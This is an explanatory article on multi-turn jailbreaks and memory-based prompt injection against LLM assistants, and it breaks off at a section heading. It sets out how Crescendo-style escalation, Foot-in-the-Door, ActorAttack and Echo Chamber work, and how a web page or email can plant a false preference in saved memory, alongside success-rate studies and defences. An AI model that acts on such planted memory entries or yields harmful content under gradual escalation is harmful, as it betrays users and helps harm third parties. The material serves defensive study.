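# Multi-turn and memory-based attacks on LLM assistants, and how they are classified

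## How conversation history and saved memory reach the model

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model with an application around it. The model produces text, and the application runs the chat window, stores past conversations, fetches documents, and selects what the model reads before each reply. Multi-turn and memory-based attacks exploit this selection step. In a multi-turn attack, someone spreads a harmful aim over several messages so that no single message has to reveal it. In a memory-based attack, someone plants false information or a hostile instruction in the memory that an assistant keeps between conversations. Researchers have classified these attacks, and security teams use the classifications to find the ones they have no defence against.

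Both kinds of attack work because a language model keeps nothing from a conversation between replies. Its general knowledge, which Anthropic calls parametric memory, is stored in weights set during training, and a chat doesn't change them. Anything specific to the conversation has to be sent again with each request.

Software developers see this directly, because they send the requests. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes each request as "independent and stateless" and shows how to include earlier messages, using a knock-knock joke as the example. To get the next line of the joke, the developer's program sends the opening "knock knock", the assistant's earlier "Who's there?" and the new message, "Orange", together. If the program sent only "Orange", the model would receive nothing to indicate that the word was part of a joke.

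A turn is a user's message and the reply to it, and a session is a continuous run of turns. The conversation history consists of the earlier turns, which the model processes again before each new reply. Some services now store this history, so the developer's program only has to send what is new. The model still processes the whole conversation every time, and OpenAI bills for all of it.

Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* points out that the assistant's side of the history need not come from the model; a developer can write it. The history is text that the application presents as the earlier conversation. People using ordinary chat products usually can't edit the assistant's side, but they can still shape it by choosing what to ask, and the model bases each new answer partly on its earlier ones.

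### What the model reads before it answers

The context window is all the text a model can refer to when it writes a reply, including the reply itself. Engineers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a limit of a million tokens for the company's recent models and 200,000 for the others. Everything in the request counts towards the limit, including the descriptions of tools (functions the model can call, for example to search the web or read the user's inbox).

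Suppose the owner of a bakery, some way into a chat about the week's orders, types "Can you answer the flour supplier?" The model might then read the following:

| Part of the context window | Who wrote it | In the bakery's case |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The application's developer | Act as an office assistant; ask before sending anything |
| Saved memories | The assistant, or a separate program, in earlier sessions | The owner likes short emails |
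| Earlier turns | The user and the model | The talk about the week's orders |
| Retrieved documents | Potentially anyone | The supplier's price list |
| Tool results | Whatever outside system the tool reached | The supplier's latest email |
| New message | The user | The request to answer the supplier |

The new message supplies six words of the model's input. The rest was already in the conversation history or saved memory, or came from outside sources, and the user may never have looked at some of it.

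Products differ in where they put saved memories. *HackedGPT*, a November 2025 study of ChatGPT by the security company Tenable, found them attached to the system instructions. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on memory, puts them before the user's request. Position matters because applications label each part of the model's input by role (system, user, assistant), and developers want the model to give their own instructions more weight than text from a web page.

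Despite the labels, models cannot reliably tell privileged text from text that a user supplied, and go partly by its style, according to 2026 research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, as summarised by the software developer Simon Willison. Willison reports that when the researchers reworded hostile text to look less like privileged text, the share of attacks that worked fell from 61% to 10%, although a human reader would take the two versions to mean the same thing. The model may therefore treat an attacker's sentence in any row of the table as an instruction.

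### How assistants write and select memories

The simplest way for a user to save a memory is to ask the assistant to remember something. OpenAI launched saved memories for ChatGPT in April 2024. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's account of how the feature has changed since, gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT to remember a trip to Singapore in July. The model calls a tool that saves the fact. The memory is stored separately from the chat. Deleting the chat does not delete the memory, according to OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*.

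Automatic extraction needs no such request. ChatGPT can save a detail because it seems useful, and since April 2025 a background process, which OpenAI calls dreaming, has compiled information about the user from past chats. The version that OpenAI released in June 2026 also updates this information, so after July the planned trip to Singapore is recorded as a trip that the user took. Some other products use a separate program for extraction, which Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, call an external memory manager. Their example is the open-source system Mem0. The manager monitors the conversation and stores memories afterwards, which they consider a weakness because a defence can't intervene while the hostile text is arriving.

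When a conversation outgrows the context window, the application can compact it. The model writes a summary that replaces the older turns, and the most recent turns can stay word for word, as Anthropic's *Compaction overview* explains. This keeps one session going and carries nothing into the next. But an instruction planted early on may survive in the summary after the original wording is gone, and a reviewer won't always be able to read the summary. OpenAI encrypts its equivalent, which OpenAI's *Compaction* describes as opaque and not meant for people to interpret.

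Agents often keep notes. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent as a language model that uses tools in a loop without supervision of each step. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, maintains an index file and a set of topic files, and edits them as it works. Developers can give other Claude-based agents the same ability with Anthropic's *Memory tool*. The model asks to create, change or read a file, and the developer's application carries out the operation on storage the developer controls. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code treats its notes as context, not as enforced settings. The model may therefore ignore a sensible rule in the file, and only its own judgment would stop it from following a bad one.

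Saved text affects the model only when it is loaded into a later context window. The simplest method is to load all of it, which is roughly what Tenable found ChatGPT doing in 2025. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its memory index, whichever comes first, and the model opens the topic files as needed. Many systems search by similarity. A program converts each saved entry and the new request into lists of numbers called embeddings, which are designed to be similar for texts with related meanings, and then picks the entries whose embeddings are closest to the request's. ChatGPT's current memory system searches for relevant material when that seems likely to improve the answer.

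Giving the model only some of the conversation history and saved memory helps because models become less accurate as the context window fills up, but it also makes the process harder to inspect. OpenAI tells users that the memory summary they can view is incomplete and that the list of sources under a reply may not show everything that influenced it.

Yang and colleagues write the whole cycle in one line. Let $M_t$ be the contents of memory after session $t$. Let $\tau_t$ be everything that happened in that session: the request, the agent's actions, whatever the tools returned, and the final reply. And let $x_t$ be the user's request. Then

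$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t), \qquad c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t),$$

where $M_0$ is empty. $U$ stands for whatever the product does to update its memory, $\rho$ for whatever it does to choose from it, and $c_t$ is the selection that goes into the context window at the start of session $t$.

In the bakery's case, the owner mentions in session 1 that short emails are best, and $U$ stores this in $M_1$. In session 2 the owner asks for a reply to the supplier, $\rho$ selects the entry, and the draft comes out short. But $\tau_t$ includes tool results, so $U$ processes the supplier's email as well as the owner's words. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that falsely claims the user prefers to have outgoing invoices also sent to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but if $U$ stores the sentence as a preference, $\rho$ can retrieve it for every later invoice,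 long after the email has dropped out of the context window.

The notation simplifies slightly by running $U$ once, at the end of a session, whereas ChatGPT and Claude Code can both write to memory during one. Pulipaka and colleagues use a version of $U$ that only adds entries, which seems a worse fit for a process like dreaming that rewrites existing ones. With a general $U$, a planted sentence can also change form, or merge with something true, between the session that saved it and the session that uses it.

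### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak gets a model to produce output that its safety training or rules forbid. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, and it is indirect when the text arrives in a document, page or email that the model reads. Willison (2024) objected to the common practice of treating the two terms as synonyms. The maxime.sh post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* repeats Willison's wording, in which jailbreaking targets the safety filters in the model itself, while prompt injection requires an application that joins trusted text to untrusted text.

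It is often more useful for a defender to ask who the victim is. In a jailbreak, the user is usually the attacker, and the victim is the company whose rules the model breaks or a third person whom the output helps to harm. In prompt injection, the user is usually the victim, and the attacker is someone who wrote a page or an email and is no longer present. But Willison's definition of prompt injection also covers a user who types something that overrides the developer's instructions, which makes the developer the victim. The rule of thumb still sorts the best-known cases well enough. Crescendo, a conversation that escalates step by step, is a jailbreak, while SpAIware, which planted instructions in ChatGPT's saved memory, is prompt injection.

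A guessing game shows how multi-turn and memory-based attacks can get past a filter that checks each message on its own. The developer's instructions give the assistant a secret word, "lighthouse", and forbid it to reveal the word before the player guesses it. The filter blocks any message in which the player asks for the word.

A player can use a very mild multi-turn jailbreak to cheat in a guessing game where the assistant must keep a word secret. The player asks whether the thing is a building, then whether it stands by the sea, and the assistant answers both questions, as the game requires. The player then types, "Write a rhyme about it, with a title." The filter lets this message through because "it" could refer to anything without the earlier turns. The model does receive those turns, in which "it" is a lighthouse, so the title may well reveal the word.

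Another player, who is honest, asks the assistant to summarise a web page of puzzle tips. Somebody has added a line to the page saying that this player likes to see the answer at the end of every reply, and the assistant saves this as a preference. A week later, the player types "Another round?" and the assistant immediately gives the word. The filter received only a summary request and a two-word question from this player.

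Extending the filter to web pages might not help much, because the planted line looks like a preference someone could really have. A monitor needs what security researchers would call a larger observation scope, which can be one turn, one session, or several linked sessions. Reading the full session would probably be enough to catch the cheat. The honest player's spoiled game is harder to detect, because a monitor would have to inspect what the assistant wrote to memory in the first session or trace the odd behaviour in the second session back to it.

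### Success rates, taxonomies and coverage

Most experiments on these attacks report an attack success rate, the share of attempts or of target requests that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person or another language model. Counting attempts can give a very different rate from counting requests. If a tester tries ten forbidden requests ten times each, and the model complies with each request twice, the rate is 20% by attempts and 100% by requests.

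Measuring an attack on memory takes more than one success rate. Yang and colleagues point out that the standard rate covers only the session in which the hostile text arrives, so they count the effects on later sessions separately. Pulipaka and colleagues separately measure whether the assistant saved the planted entry, whether a later session retrieved it, and whether the model then acted on it. A high rate for one stage can be misleading because the attack succeeds only if every stage does. If each stage worked half the time, given that the one before it had worked, the whole attack would succeed one time in eight.

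A taxonomy sorts attacks into named categories, with stated rules for what belongs in each. Its makers have to choose what to sort by, and that choice determines which attacks are grouped together. Sorting by outcome puts the two guessing games in one category, because the secret word comes out early in both, even though their routes to that outcome have little in common.

Coverage is the share of listed categories for which a defender has a control, a detection or a test. A security team with at least one of these for nine of twelve categories has 75% coverage. Coverage doesn't measure quality, so a filter that stops one attack in fifty counts as much as one that stops them all. Attacks missing from the list also don't lower the score.

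## Crescendo: a conversation that escalates step by step

Microsoft researchers Russinovich, Salem and Eldan described a method they call Crescendo in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (April 2024). The player who cheated at the guessing game by asking for a rhyme was using the same method on a very small scale. Many later studies of multi-turn jailbreaks use Crescendo as a point of comparison.

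The attacker opens with a general, harmless question related to the forbidden subject. Each later message asks for slightly more and refers to what the model has just written, often only as "it" or "that". The attacker never has to state the aim or supply any forbidden text. The model writes the sensitive material a piece at a time, and every piece enters the conversation history. A classification of 45 multi-turn jailbreaks has four categories, including dialogue escalation, which covers this method.

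If the model refuses, the attacker can start a new conversation or, where the chat product allows it, edit the refused message. The refusal is then no longer in the conversation history, so it can't influence the next reply. The provider may still have it in a log, though, and a series of refused and reworded questions could be one of the easier signs of the attack to spot.

### The original tests

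Russinovich and colleagues first ran Crescendo by hand. They tried ten forbidden requests, on subjects from weapons to election misinformation, against seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, with at most four attempts for each pairing of request and model. The attack succeeded in 69 of the 70 pairings, although two of the results set off a filter on Gemini's output.

They then built Crescendomation, a program that uses GPT-4 as the attacker to write each question based on the target's latest reply. Another copy of GPT-4 judges whether the reply fulfills the attacker's request. This judge sometimes found that a reply fulfilled the request but did not count it as a success, on the grounds that such a reply would break safety rules. The researchers added a second judge to review the first one's reasoning, and checked the highest-scoring replies themselves.

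The main automated test used 50 requests from AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests, with ten separate runs for each. The researchers compared Crescendo with four other jailbreaks:

| | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo: average success rate over all runs | 56.2% | 82.6% |
| Best rival: average success rate | 40.0% | 42.4% |
| Crescendo: requests with at least one success | 98% | 100% |
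| Best rival: requests with at least one success | 86% | 92% |

Crescendo failed in nearly half of its runs against GPT-4, but it succeeded at least once on 49 of the 50 requests. The paper's abstract reports that Crescendo outperformed other attacks by 29–61% on GPT-4 and 49–71% on Gemini Pro. These percentages are the differences in success rate divided by Crescendo's own success rate. The differences themselves are about 16 to 34 percentage points on GPT-4 and 40 to 59 on Gemini Pro.

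The researchers also took questions that had worked on one model and replayed them on another. This succeeded nearly every time for some requests and almost never for others, probably because the later questions referred to replies the second model hadn't given. Testing with a fixed list of prompts will therefore tend to understate the danger. Russinovich and colleagues suggest testing models with the program itself, which Microsoft distributes in its open-source testing toolkit.

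All of these results are history as far as particular models go.

### Relatives that change one thing

The first relative changes what happens after a cautious reply. Weng, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Foot-In-The-Door*, raise the harmfulness of their questions in small steps, as Crescendo does, but when the model's last answer falls short of the question, they ask it to revise the answer to fit. They report an average success rate of 94% across seven models on a set of 100 requests, with three attempts at each. (Their figure for GPT-4o is 88% in the results table and 93% in the text.)

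Unlike Crescendo, ActorAttack (later renamed ActorBreaker) starts with a person, book or movement connected to the forbidden subject and approaches the subject from there. *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how the attacking model can draft the whole conversation beforehand by guessing the target's replies, so the method depends less than Crescendo on the actual replies. It succeeded on 60% of requests against OpenAI's reasoning model o1, compared with 14% for Crescendo. The written reasoning from o1 first went over OpenAI's content policy and then listed how to answer the question.

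*The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak* (Alobaid, Jordà Roca and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack from the security company NeuralTrust that differs from Crescendo in where it gets the material to escalate. The attacker plants innocuous-looking hints at the start, then has the model elaborate on passages of its own text. Across 12 tasks and seven models, Echo Chamber succeeded 45.0% of the time and Crescendo 28.6%. The difference seems to be about a dozen conversations, and Crescendo did better on the fraud tasks.

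These three attacks hide the subject at first, but a 2026 attack by Wang, Sycara and Xie hides only the purpose. *Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception* describes how the attack stays close to the forbidden subject from the first message and keeps up a respectable reason for asking. It reports high success rates against GPT-5-thinking and Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to judge the safety of its own answer and to help as far as it safely can, whereas older models refused requests that looked harmful. Wang and colleagues found that the model sometimes declined the question but offered an alternative that was itself harmful, which they call para-jailbreaking. A judge that only checks whether the model answered the question would record this as a refusal.

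These methods are hard to rank. Crescendo scored 56% and 83% in its inventors' main test, an average of 49% in Ren and colleagues' results, and 29% in NeuralTrust's, but each test used different models, tasks and judges. In each comparison, the testers had invented the winning attack. *MT-JailBench* (2026) addresses this by splitting multi-turn attacks into components and comparing them under fixed conditions. It describes a common pattern in which early turns set up a harmless context and slip in assumptions that the model has already accepted by the time the request becomes more explicit.

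### Why earlier turns change later replies

Researchers have proposed three explanations for Crescendo's success: the model stays consistent with what it has already said, recent text influences it more than older text, and each message looks acceptable on its own. All three could be partly true, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The consistency explanation comes from psychology. In a 1966 experiment, people who had agreed to display a small sign about safe driving were much more willing to put up a large, ugly one later. *Foot In The Door* (2024), which predates the paper by Weng and colleagues, used cognitive consistency to explain jailbreaks in general, and Russinovich and colleagues drew the same comparison two months later. Some of the evidence from Weng and colleagues fits this explanation. When they stopped asking the model to revise its cautious answers, the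 success rate against Llama 3 fell from 98% to 79%. But it stayed at 92% against Llama 3.1, and the revision requests may have helped simply because they pushed the model one more time.

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) ran a more direct test in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. They examined the internal representations, the lists of numbers a model computes for each token, in two versions of Llama 3 8B. One version had circuit breakers, extra training that disrupts the model's representations of harmful content so that it can't continue writing it. The researchers used single-turn examples to train classifiers to distinguish the representations of harmful replies from those of harmless ones. The classifiers were over 99% accurate on examples held out from training.

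They then took five successful Crescendo conversations and varied how much of each one the model received. Let $p_i$ be the attacker's $i$-th message and $r_i$ the reply to it, in a conversation of $n$ turns. The input was

$$x_k = (p_{n-k+1},\, r_{n-k+1},\, \dots,\, p_n,\, r_n),$$

so $k = 1$ is the last turn alone and $k = n$ is the whole conversation. The researchers always examined the same words, those of the final harmful reply $r_n$. As $k$ rose, the classifiers tended to label fewer of those words as harmful. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a blunt request for the same thing, the share went up sharply.

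Two variations bear on consistency. In one, Bullwinkel and colleagues put the whole history, including the model's replies, into a single user message. The results were nearly identical, although removing the label should matter if the model were sticking to its own earlier statements. In the other, they blocked the influence of the earlier replies on the last one. This made the final reply register as more harmful in some conversations and had very little effect in others. The content of the earlier replies can therefore matter, but labelling them as the model's own doesn't seem to make a difference. This agrees with the research Willison summarised on how unreliably models use role labels. A model continues whatever text it is given, so "consistency" may be too human a word for this behaviour.

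The idea that recent text has more influence began as an intuition, and nobody in this line of work has isolated the effect. Weng and colleagues found that the later turns of their attack contributed more than the early ones, but the later turns were also more harmful. In the Microsoft experiment, the biggest drop usually came when going from $k = 1$ to $k = 2$. But the researchers always added turns from the most recent backwards, so the drop could come from having any history at all.

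Crescendo's effect seems to build up over the conversation, at least in one short example on one model. In one of the original experiments, Russinovich and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B three requests: a short history of English profanity, a short history of one swear word, and a paragraph using "it". They measured how likely the model was to begin its answer with "Sure" rather than the "I" of "I cannot". The third request had a 99.9% chance of success with both earlier turns in place, but only 17.3% with just the second. In a related test, they fed the model its previous reply one sentence at a time, and the chance of success rose as the text accumulated. It still reached 100% after they deleted the most influential sentence.

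The same example provides some of the best evidence for the third explanation. When the researchers kept both earlier turns but changed the last request to name the swear word instead of saying "it", success fell below 1%. The history was the same, so neither consistency nor recency easily explains the fall. The model apparently reacted to the wording of the final message. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, also reports that prompts that look benign alone become effective attacks within a conversation, and are more effective in longer ones. However, it sorts conversations by the number of turns they needed, so the long and short ones may differ in other ways.

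The 17.3% figure shows that a harmless-looking last message is not enough by itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that Crescendo works because no prompt contains anything explicit enough to trigger a refusal, and by the last turn the history contains everything the model needs to produce the harmful answer. This seems the most plausible account so far, but it rests on five conversations and two versions of one small model, and the researchers acknowledge that their classifiers may be detecting some difference other than harmfulness.

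### What Microsoft changed

*How Microsoft discovers and mitigates evolving attacks against AI guardrails* explains that Microsoft's standard filter also had trouble detecting Crescendo, because it looked for harmful intent in each prompt and no single Crescendo prompt contained any. Keywords didn't help identify the attack either.

Microsoft updated its AI products, including the Copilot assistants, and added two layers of defence. The first is an input filter that reads the prior conversation as well as the newest message. Microsoft says that giving its existing detectors this longer text, without improving them, made Crescendo significantly less effective, but it gives no figure. The second layer is a separate AI system, trained on examples of attacks, that checks both the user's prompts and the model's output. The attacker has less opportunity to influence this system because it is not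 part of the conversation. The researchers had also reported Crescendo to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, and one of those companies worked with them on its filters.

It is unclear how well such filters work. A year after the first paper, Russinovich and Salem (2025) wrote in *Crescendo* that they knew of no defences against multi-turn jailbreaks other than output filters. This seems to conflict with Microsoft's account of its input filter, unless the two researchers were counting only defences that stop the attack completely. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) nevertheless argues that a detector has to reason over the whole dialogue.

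*D-Judge* (2026) instead misleads the attacker's program. The defence rewrites the target's replies without changing their meaning, so that the attacker's judge scores a harmless reply as progress, which misdirects the next questions. Rewriting only the first reply cut the attack's success substantially. The defence would presumably do much less against a human attacker, who can see that the reply is useless.

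### People against defences

In August 2024, Li, Han and colleagues at the company Scale AI and the University of California, Berkeley, published *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, which tested four defences against human attackers. The developers of these defences, which included circuit breakers, had evaluated them mainly with automated single-turn attacks. All four defences were modified versions of Llama 3 8B, and the researchers added no separate filters.

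Experienced red teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, worked through a chat window with no access to the model's internals. Up to three of them tried each request independently, with up to 30 minutes each. Human reviewers and GPT-4o then checked the apparent successes. For comparison, the researchers ran six automated attacks on each request and counted a success if any of the six worked.

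The human red teamers had a higher success rate than all six automated attacks combined, by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points on the three defences where the researchers could run both. They succeeded on 70.4% of the 240 requests against the fourth defence, Cygnet, whose developers had reported a 0% success rate for every attack they tried. Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence. Ranking the defences by their automated scores also gave the wrong order, because Cygnet had resisted automated attacks better than circuit breakers did but resisted people less well.

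In the study by Li and colleagues, nearly 92% of the successful attacks took more than one turn. One tactic that worked against every defence was a series of individually harmless turns, which the researchers liken to Crescendo. But they warn against directly comparing their results with those of automated attacks, because the study replaced both programs with people and single prompts with conversations. They suggest a follow-up study that limits people to one turn. They left Crescendo out of their automated attacks because its code wasn't yet available.

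Bullwinkel and colleagues later tested automated Crescendo attacks, in which a program holds the conversation. These succeeded 54.2% of the time against the model with circuit breakers, compared with an average of 3.8% for the single-turn attacks that the defence's developers had tried. However, the program could reword refused questions up to ten times in each run, and researchers still dispute how much of the success of multi-turn attacks comes from the conversation rather than the extra attempts.

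## Cisco's comparison of single-turn and multi-turn tests

To measure how much a conversation helps an attacker, researchers have to test the same models with and without one. In May 2026, Conley and Chang of the networking company Cisco published *Proprietary Problems*, which tested 15 closed models (models whose developers keep the weights private) in this way. Some multi-turn attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 7.9% to 88.3%. Models that did well on single prompts did not always do well in conversation.

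Cisco presents the findings as input for its security product, AI Defense. Conley and Chang conclude that companies need defences outside the model, which is the kind of product Cisco sells. The figures may still be sound, but this commercial interest is a reason to examine the method closely.

### How the test worked

Each model received the same 2,006 single prompts. In the multi-turn tests, the researchers ran 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, an average of about 466 attacks and 97 conversations per model. The attacker could adapt to the model's replies and used five strategies, which were role-play, misleading or ambiguous context, rewording a refused request, splitting a request into pieces and reassembling the answers, and gradual escalation in the style of Crescendo.

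The models ran without the system instructions and filters that a finished product would add. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* quotes Chang as saying that such guardrails reduce the risk but do not eliminate it.

Cisco's multi-turn success rate is the share of attacks that succeed, not the share of conversations with a successful attack. The average conversation contains nearly five attacks, so a model with a low rate could still fail at least once in many conversations. If the attacks were independent, the 11.2% rate for Claude Opus 4.5 would mean at least one success in about 43% of conversations. They probably aren't independent, so the actual share is likely lower, but the report doesn't include it.

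The report also does not describe the judge. Conley and Chang used success labels already in Cisco's dataset. They treat the mix of human and automated review, and how often reviewers agreed, as outside the report's scope.

Cisco gives 95% error margins, the largest of which for a single-turn rate is 2.1 percentage points either way. The same formula gives margins of about 2.5 to 4.5 points for the multi-turn rates, if each model faced the average number of attacks. But the formula treats every attack as independent, so the real multi-turn margins are probably wider.

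### Rates and rankings

The table compares 10 of the 15 models. The single-turn figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026).

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% | +54.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | +55.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% | +19.5 |
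| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | −34.1 |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% | −34.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | +21.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% | +18.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% | +12.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | +9.0 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | −26.2 |

The other five (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano) had multi-turn rates between 12.2% and 13.5%. These five and Claude Opus 4.5 are too close to rank.

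The larger changes between single-turn and multi-turn tests are well outside the error margins. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-worst single-turn rate of the 15 models and the best multi-turn rate. GPT-5.4 was among the best on single-turn tests, but on multi-turn tests it did about half as well as its smaller versions.

Of the five strategies, role-play had the highest average success rate (29.9%) and Crescendo-style escalation had the lowest (20.0%). Success rates varied much more between models. Under every strategy, the rate against the most vulnerable model was at least 79.5 percentage points higher than the rate against the least vulnerable.

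The lower multi-turn rates for Amazon's models point to a problem with the comparison. An attacker can always open a conversation with the single-turn prompt, so allowing more turns shouldn't make a model harder to attack. The lower rates more likely come from differences between the two sets of attacks, or from how Cisco counts them. Cisco chose its prompts partly because they were effective, and the report doesn't say that the two sets had the same harmful aims. If such differences can lower one model's rate by 35 points, they may also account for part of Gemini 3 Pro's 55-point rise. Conley and Chang call the design comparative, not causal.

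Cisco nevertheless recommends a manual review of any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points. This rule would flag Nova 2 Lite but not Claude Opus 4.6, even though Opus's multi-turn rate was twice as high as Nova's.

### Open-weight and newer models

Cisco had already tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) describes automated single-turn and multi-turn attacks on these models. The tests used more than 1,000 prompts per model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Multi-Turn Attacks Expose Weaknesses in Open-Weight LLM Models*. Multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single-turn attacks. Multi-turn success rates ranged from 25.9% for a small Google model, as Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco* reported,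 to 92.8% for Mistral Large-2.

Cisco concludes from the two studies that vulnerability to multi-turn attacks is a structural property of current models, open or closed. All 23 models were vulnerable to some degree. But the claim that attacks succeed more often over multiple turns is weaker for the closed models, because single-turn attacks succeeded more often against Amazon's three.

In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) tested models newer than Cisco's 15, running two automated multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful requests with five turns for each. X-Teaming, which uses several AI agents to plan and revise the conversation, succeeded on 13.8% of the requests against GPT-5.6 Luna, 23.9% against DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 46.5% against Gemini 3.8 Flash. ActorBreaker succeeded on 8.2%, 11.3% and 26.4% respectively. These rates don't show whether models have become safer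 since Cisco's test, because the attacks, requests and scoring all differ. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

### More turns or more attempts?

A conversation gives an attacker several chances. If a request succeeds with probability $p$ on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A request that succeeds 10% of the time would succeed at least once in five tries 41% of the time, even if the earlier messages did nothing to prepare for the later ones. *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025) likens multi-turn attacks to resampling, in which the attacker keeps asking until the model gives a suitable answer. If this is right, a fair single-turn test should allow as many attempts as the conversation has turns. This problem may affect Cisco's rates less than most, because they include every failed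 attack.

*SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether persistence was enough to get harmful requests answered. This Li is not the one who led the Scale AI study. The paper compared three approaches on 100 harmful requests: asking directly, repeating the request with small changes of wording after refusals, and using Foot-in-the-Door to escalate from harmless questions. Both multi-turn approaches were limited to ten turns, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The last column below is calculated from the direct rate, using the formula above.

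| Model | Direct | Repeated | Escalation | Ten independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% | over 99% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% | 40% |

Repeating the direct attempts added only two to six points, so extra attempts don't explain the whole difference between the direct and escalation rates. Those two rates alone wouldn't rule out that explanation, because for three of the four models, ten independent tries would give almost the same rate as escalation.

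The formula fails here because the tries aren't independent. A 12% success rate could mean that a model always answers 12 of 100 requests and always refuses the other 88, so asking again would change nothing. Escalation evidently succeeded on many requests where repetition failed.

This is good evidence against simple persistence, but weaker evidence against resampling. The repeated requests formed a single conversation, so the model's earlier refusals were in its context for each new answer. An attacker who was resampling would start a new conversation each time and could use a wider range of single-turn jailbreaks, not just minor rewordings. The four models are also fairly old.

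A second experiment by Li, Wulianghai and colleagues controls the number of turns more tightly. They asked seven older open-weight models a series of preliminary questions before each of 50 harmful requests. Each question had a label for how harmful it was. The questions became steadily more harmful in one version and stayed mild in the other. Escalating questions succeeded much more often on Llama 3 (82% against 46%) and Gemma 2 (72% against 48%). Their lead on three other models was 4 to 10 points, or only two to five requests. The two versions tied on the two Vicuna models, at 96% and 100%, so a series of mild questions seems to be enough for those models.

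The same researchers also ran three versions of X-Teaming with equal limits on turns and retries. On Gemini 3.1 Flash, the newest model they tested, the attack succeeded 27% of the time when it followed a fixed plan and 47% when an attacking model reasoned about the conversation and chose its next step. On GPT-4o, the rates were 54% and 82%. The number of attempts can't explain these differences, though the stronger version also had more plans to choose from.

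*MultiBreak* compares single-turn and multi-turn attacks with the same harmful aims, allowing one attempt at each, and reports that the multi-turn attacks succeeded more often. But one multi-turn attempt contains several messages. One program generated all the single-turn prompts, and a better program might have narrowed the gap.

The multi-turn advantage may also be limited to particular attacks. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that handle payments, replays attacks in single-turn and multi-turn versions and counts the transfers the agent should not have made. Attacks with forged receipts succeeded once in 2,184 single-turn trials and 112 times in 2,183 multi-turn trials. False claims of authority went from 5 successes in 18,885 trials to 13 in 17,666, and the other categories hardly changed. Nearly all of the multi-turn advantage came from one technique in a group of similar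 sessions. The benchmark covers only payments, but its results support reporting success rates by technique, as Cisco partly does with its five strategies.

### How much of the conversation an attack needs

In October 2026 Wei and colleagues approached the question from the other direction, by deleting the start of attacks that had already succeeded. They sent the last $k$ attacker messages, unchanged, in a new conversation and let the model write new replies. If the original attack reached score $v_j$ at turn $j$, and the shortened one reached $\tilde v_{j,k}$, the effective horizon is

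$$H_{\text{eff}} = \min\{k : \tilde v_{j,k} \ge v_j - \epsilon\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest drop in score that the researchers allow. An effective horizon of 2 means that the last two messages were enough to repeat the result.

On average, about half of the messages were enough for an attack to succeed. More than half of the successful two-turn attacks worked with only the second message, which fits the resampling explanation well, since the attacker had in effect found a single-turn jailbreak on the second try. Among 111 successful five-turn attacks, the effective horizon averaged 51% of the original length, or between two and three messages. The average would have been 20% if the final message alone had always been enough, so some of the build-up seems to matter in longer attacks.

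The method may underestimate how much history an attack needs. The model writes new replies for each length the researchers try, and they count the shortest length that succeeds, so a lucky reply can end the search early. Wei and colleagues suggest repeating the replays to get more reliable estimates. They also point out that the deleted messages may have helped the attacker work out what to ask later. An attacker who doesn't yet know which messages will succeed may still need the whole conversation to find them.

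Extra attempts probably explain part of the advantage of multi-turn attacks, especially short ones. They don't explain why escalation worked better than mild questions on Llama 3 when both used the same number of turns. No experiment has compared escalation with an equal number of varied single-turn jailbreaks, each in a new conversation, on current flagship models.

### Judges, turn limits and retries

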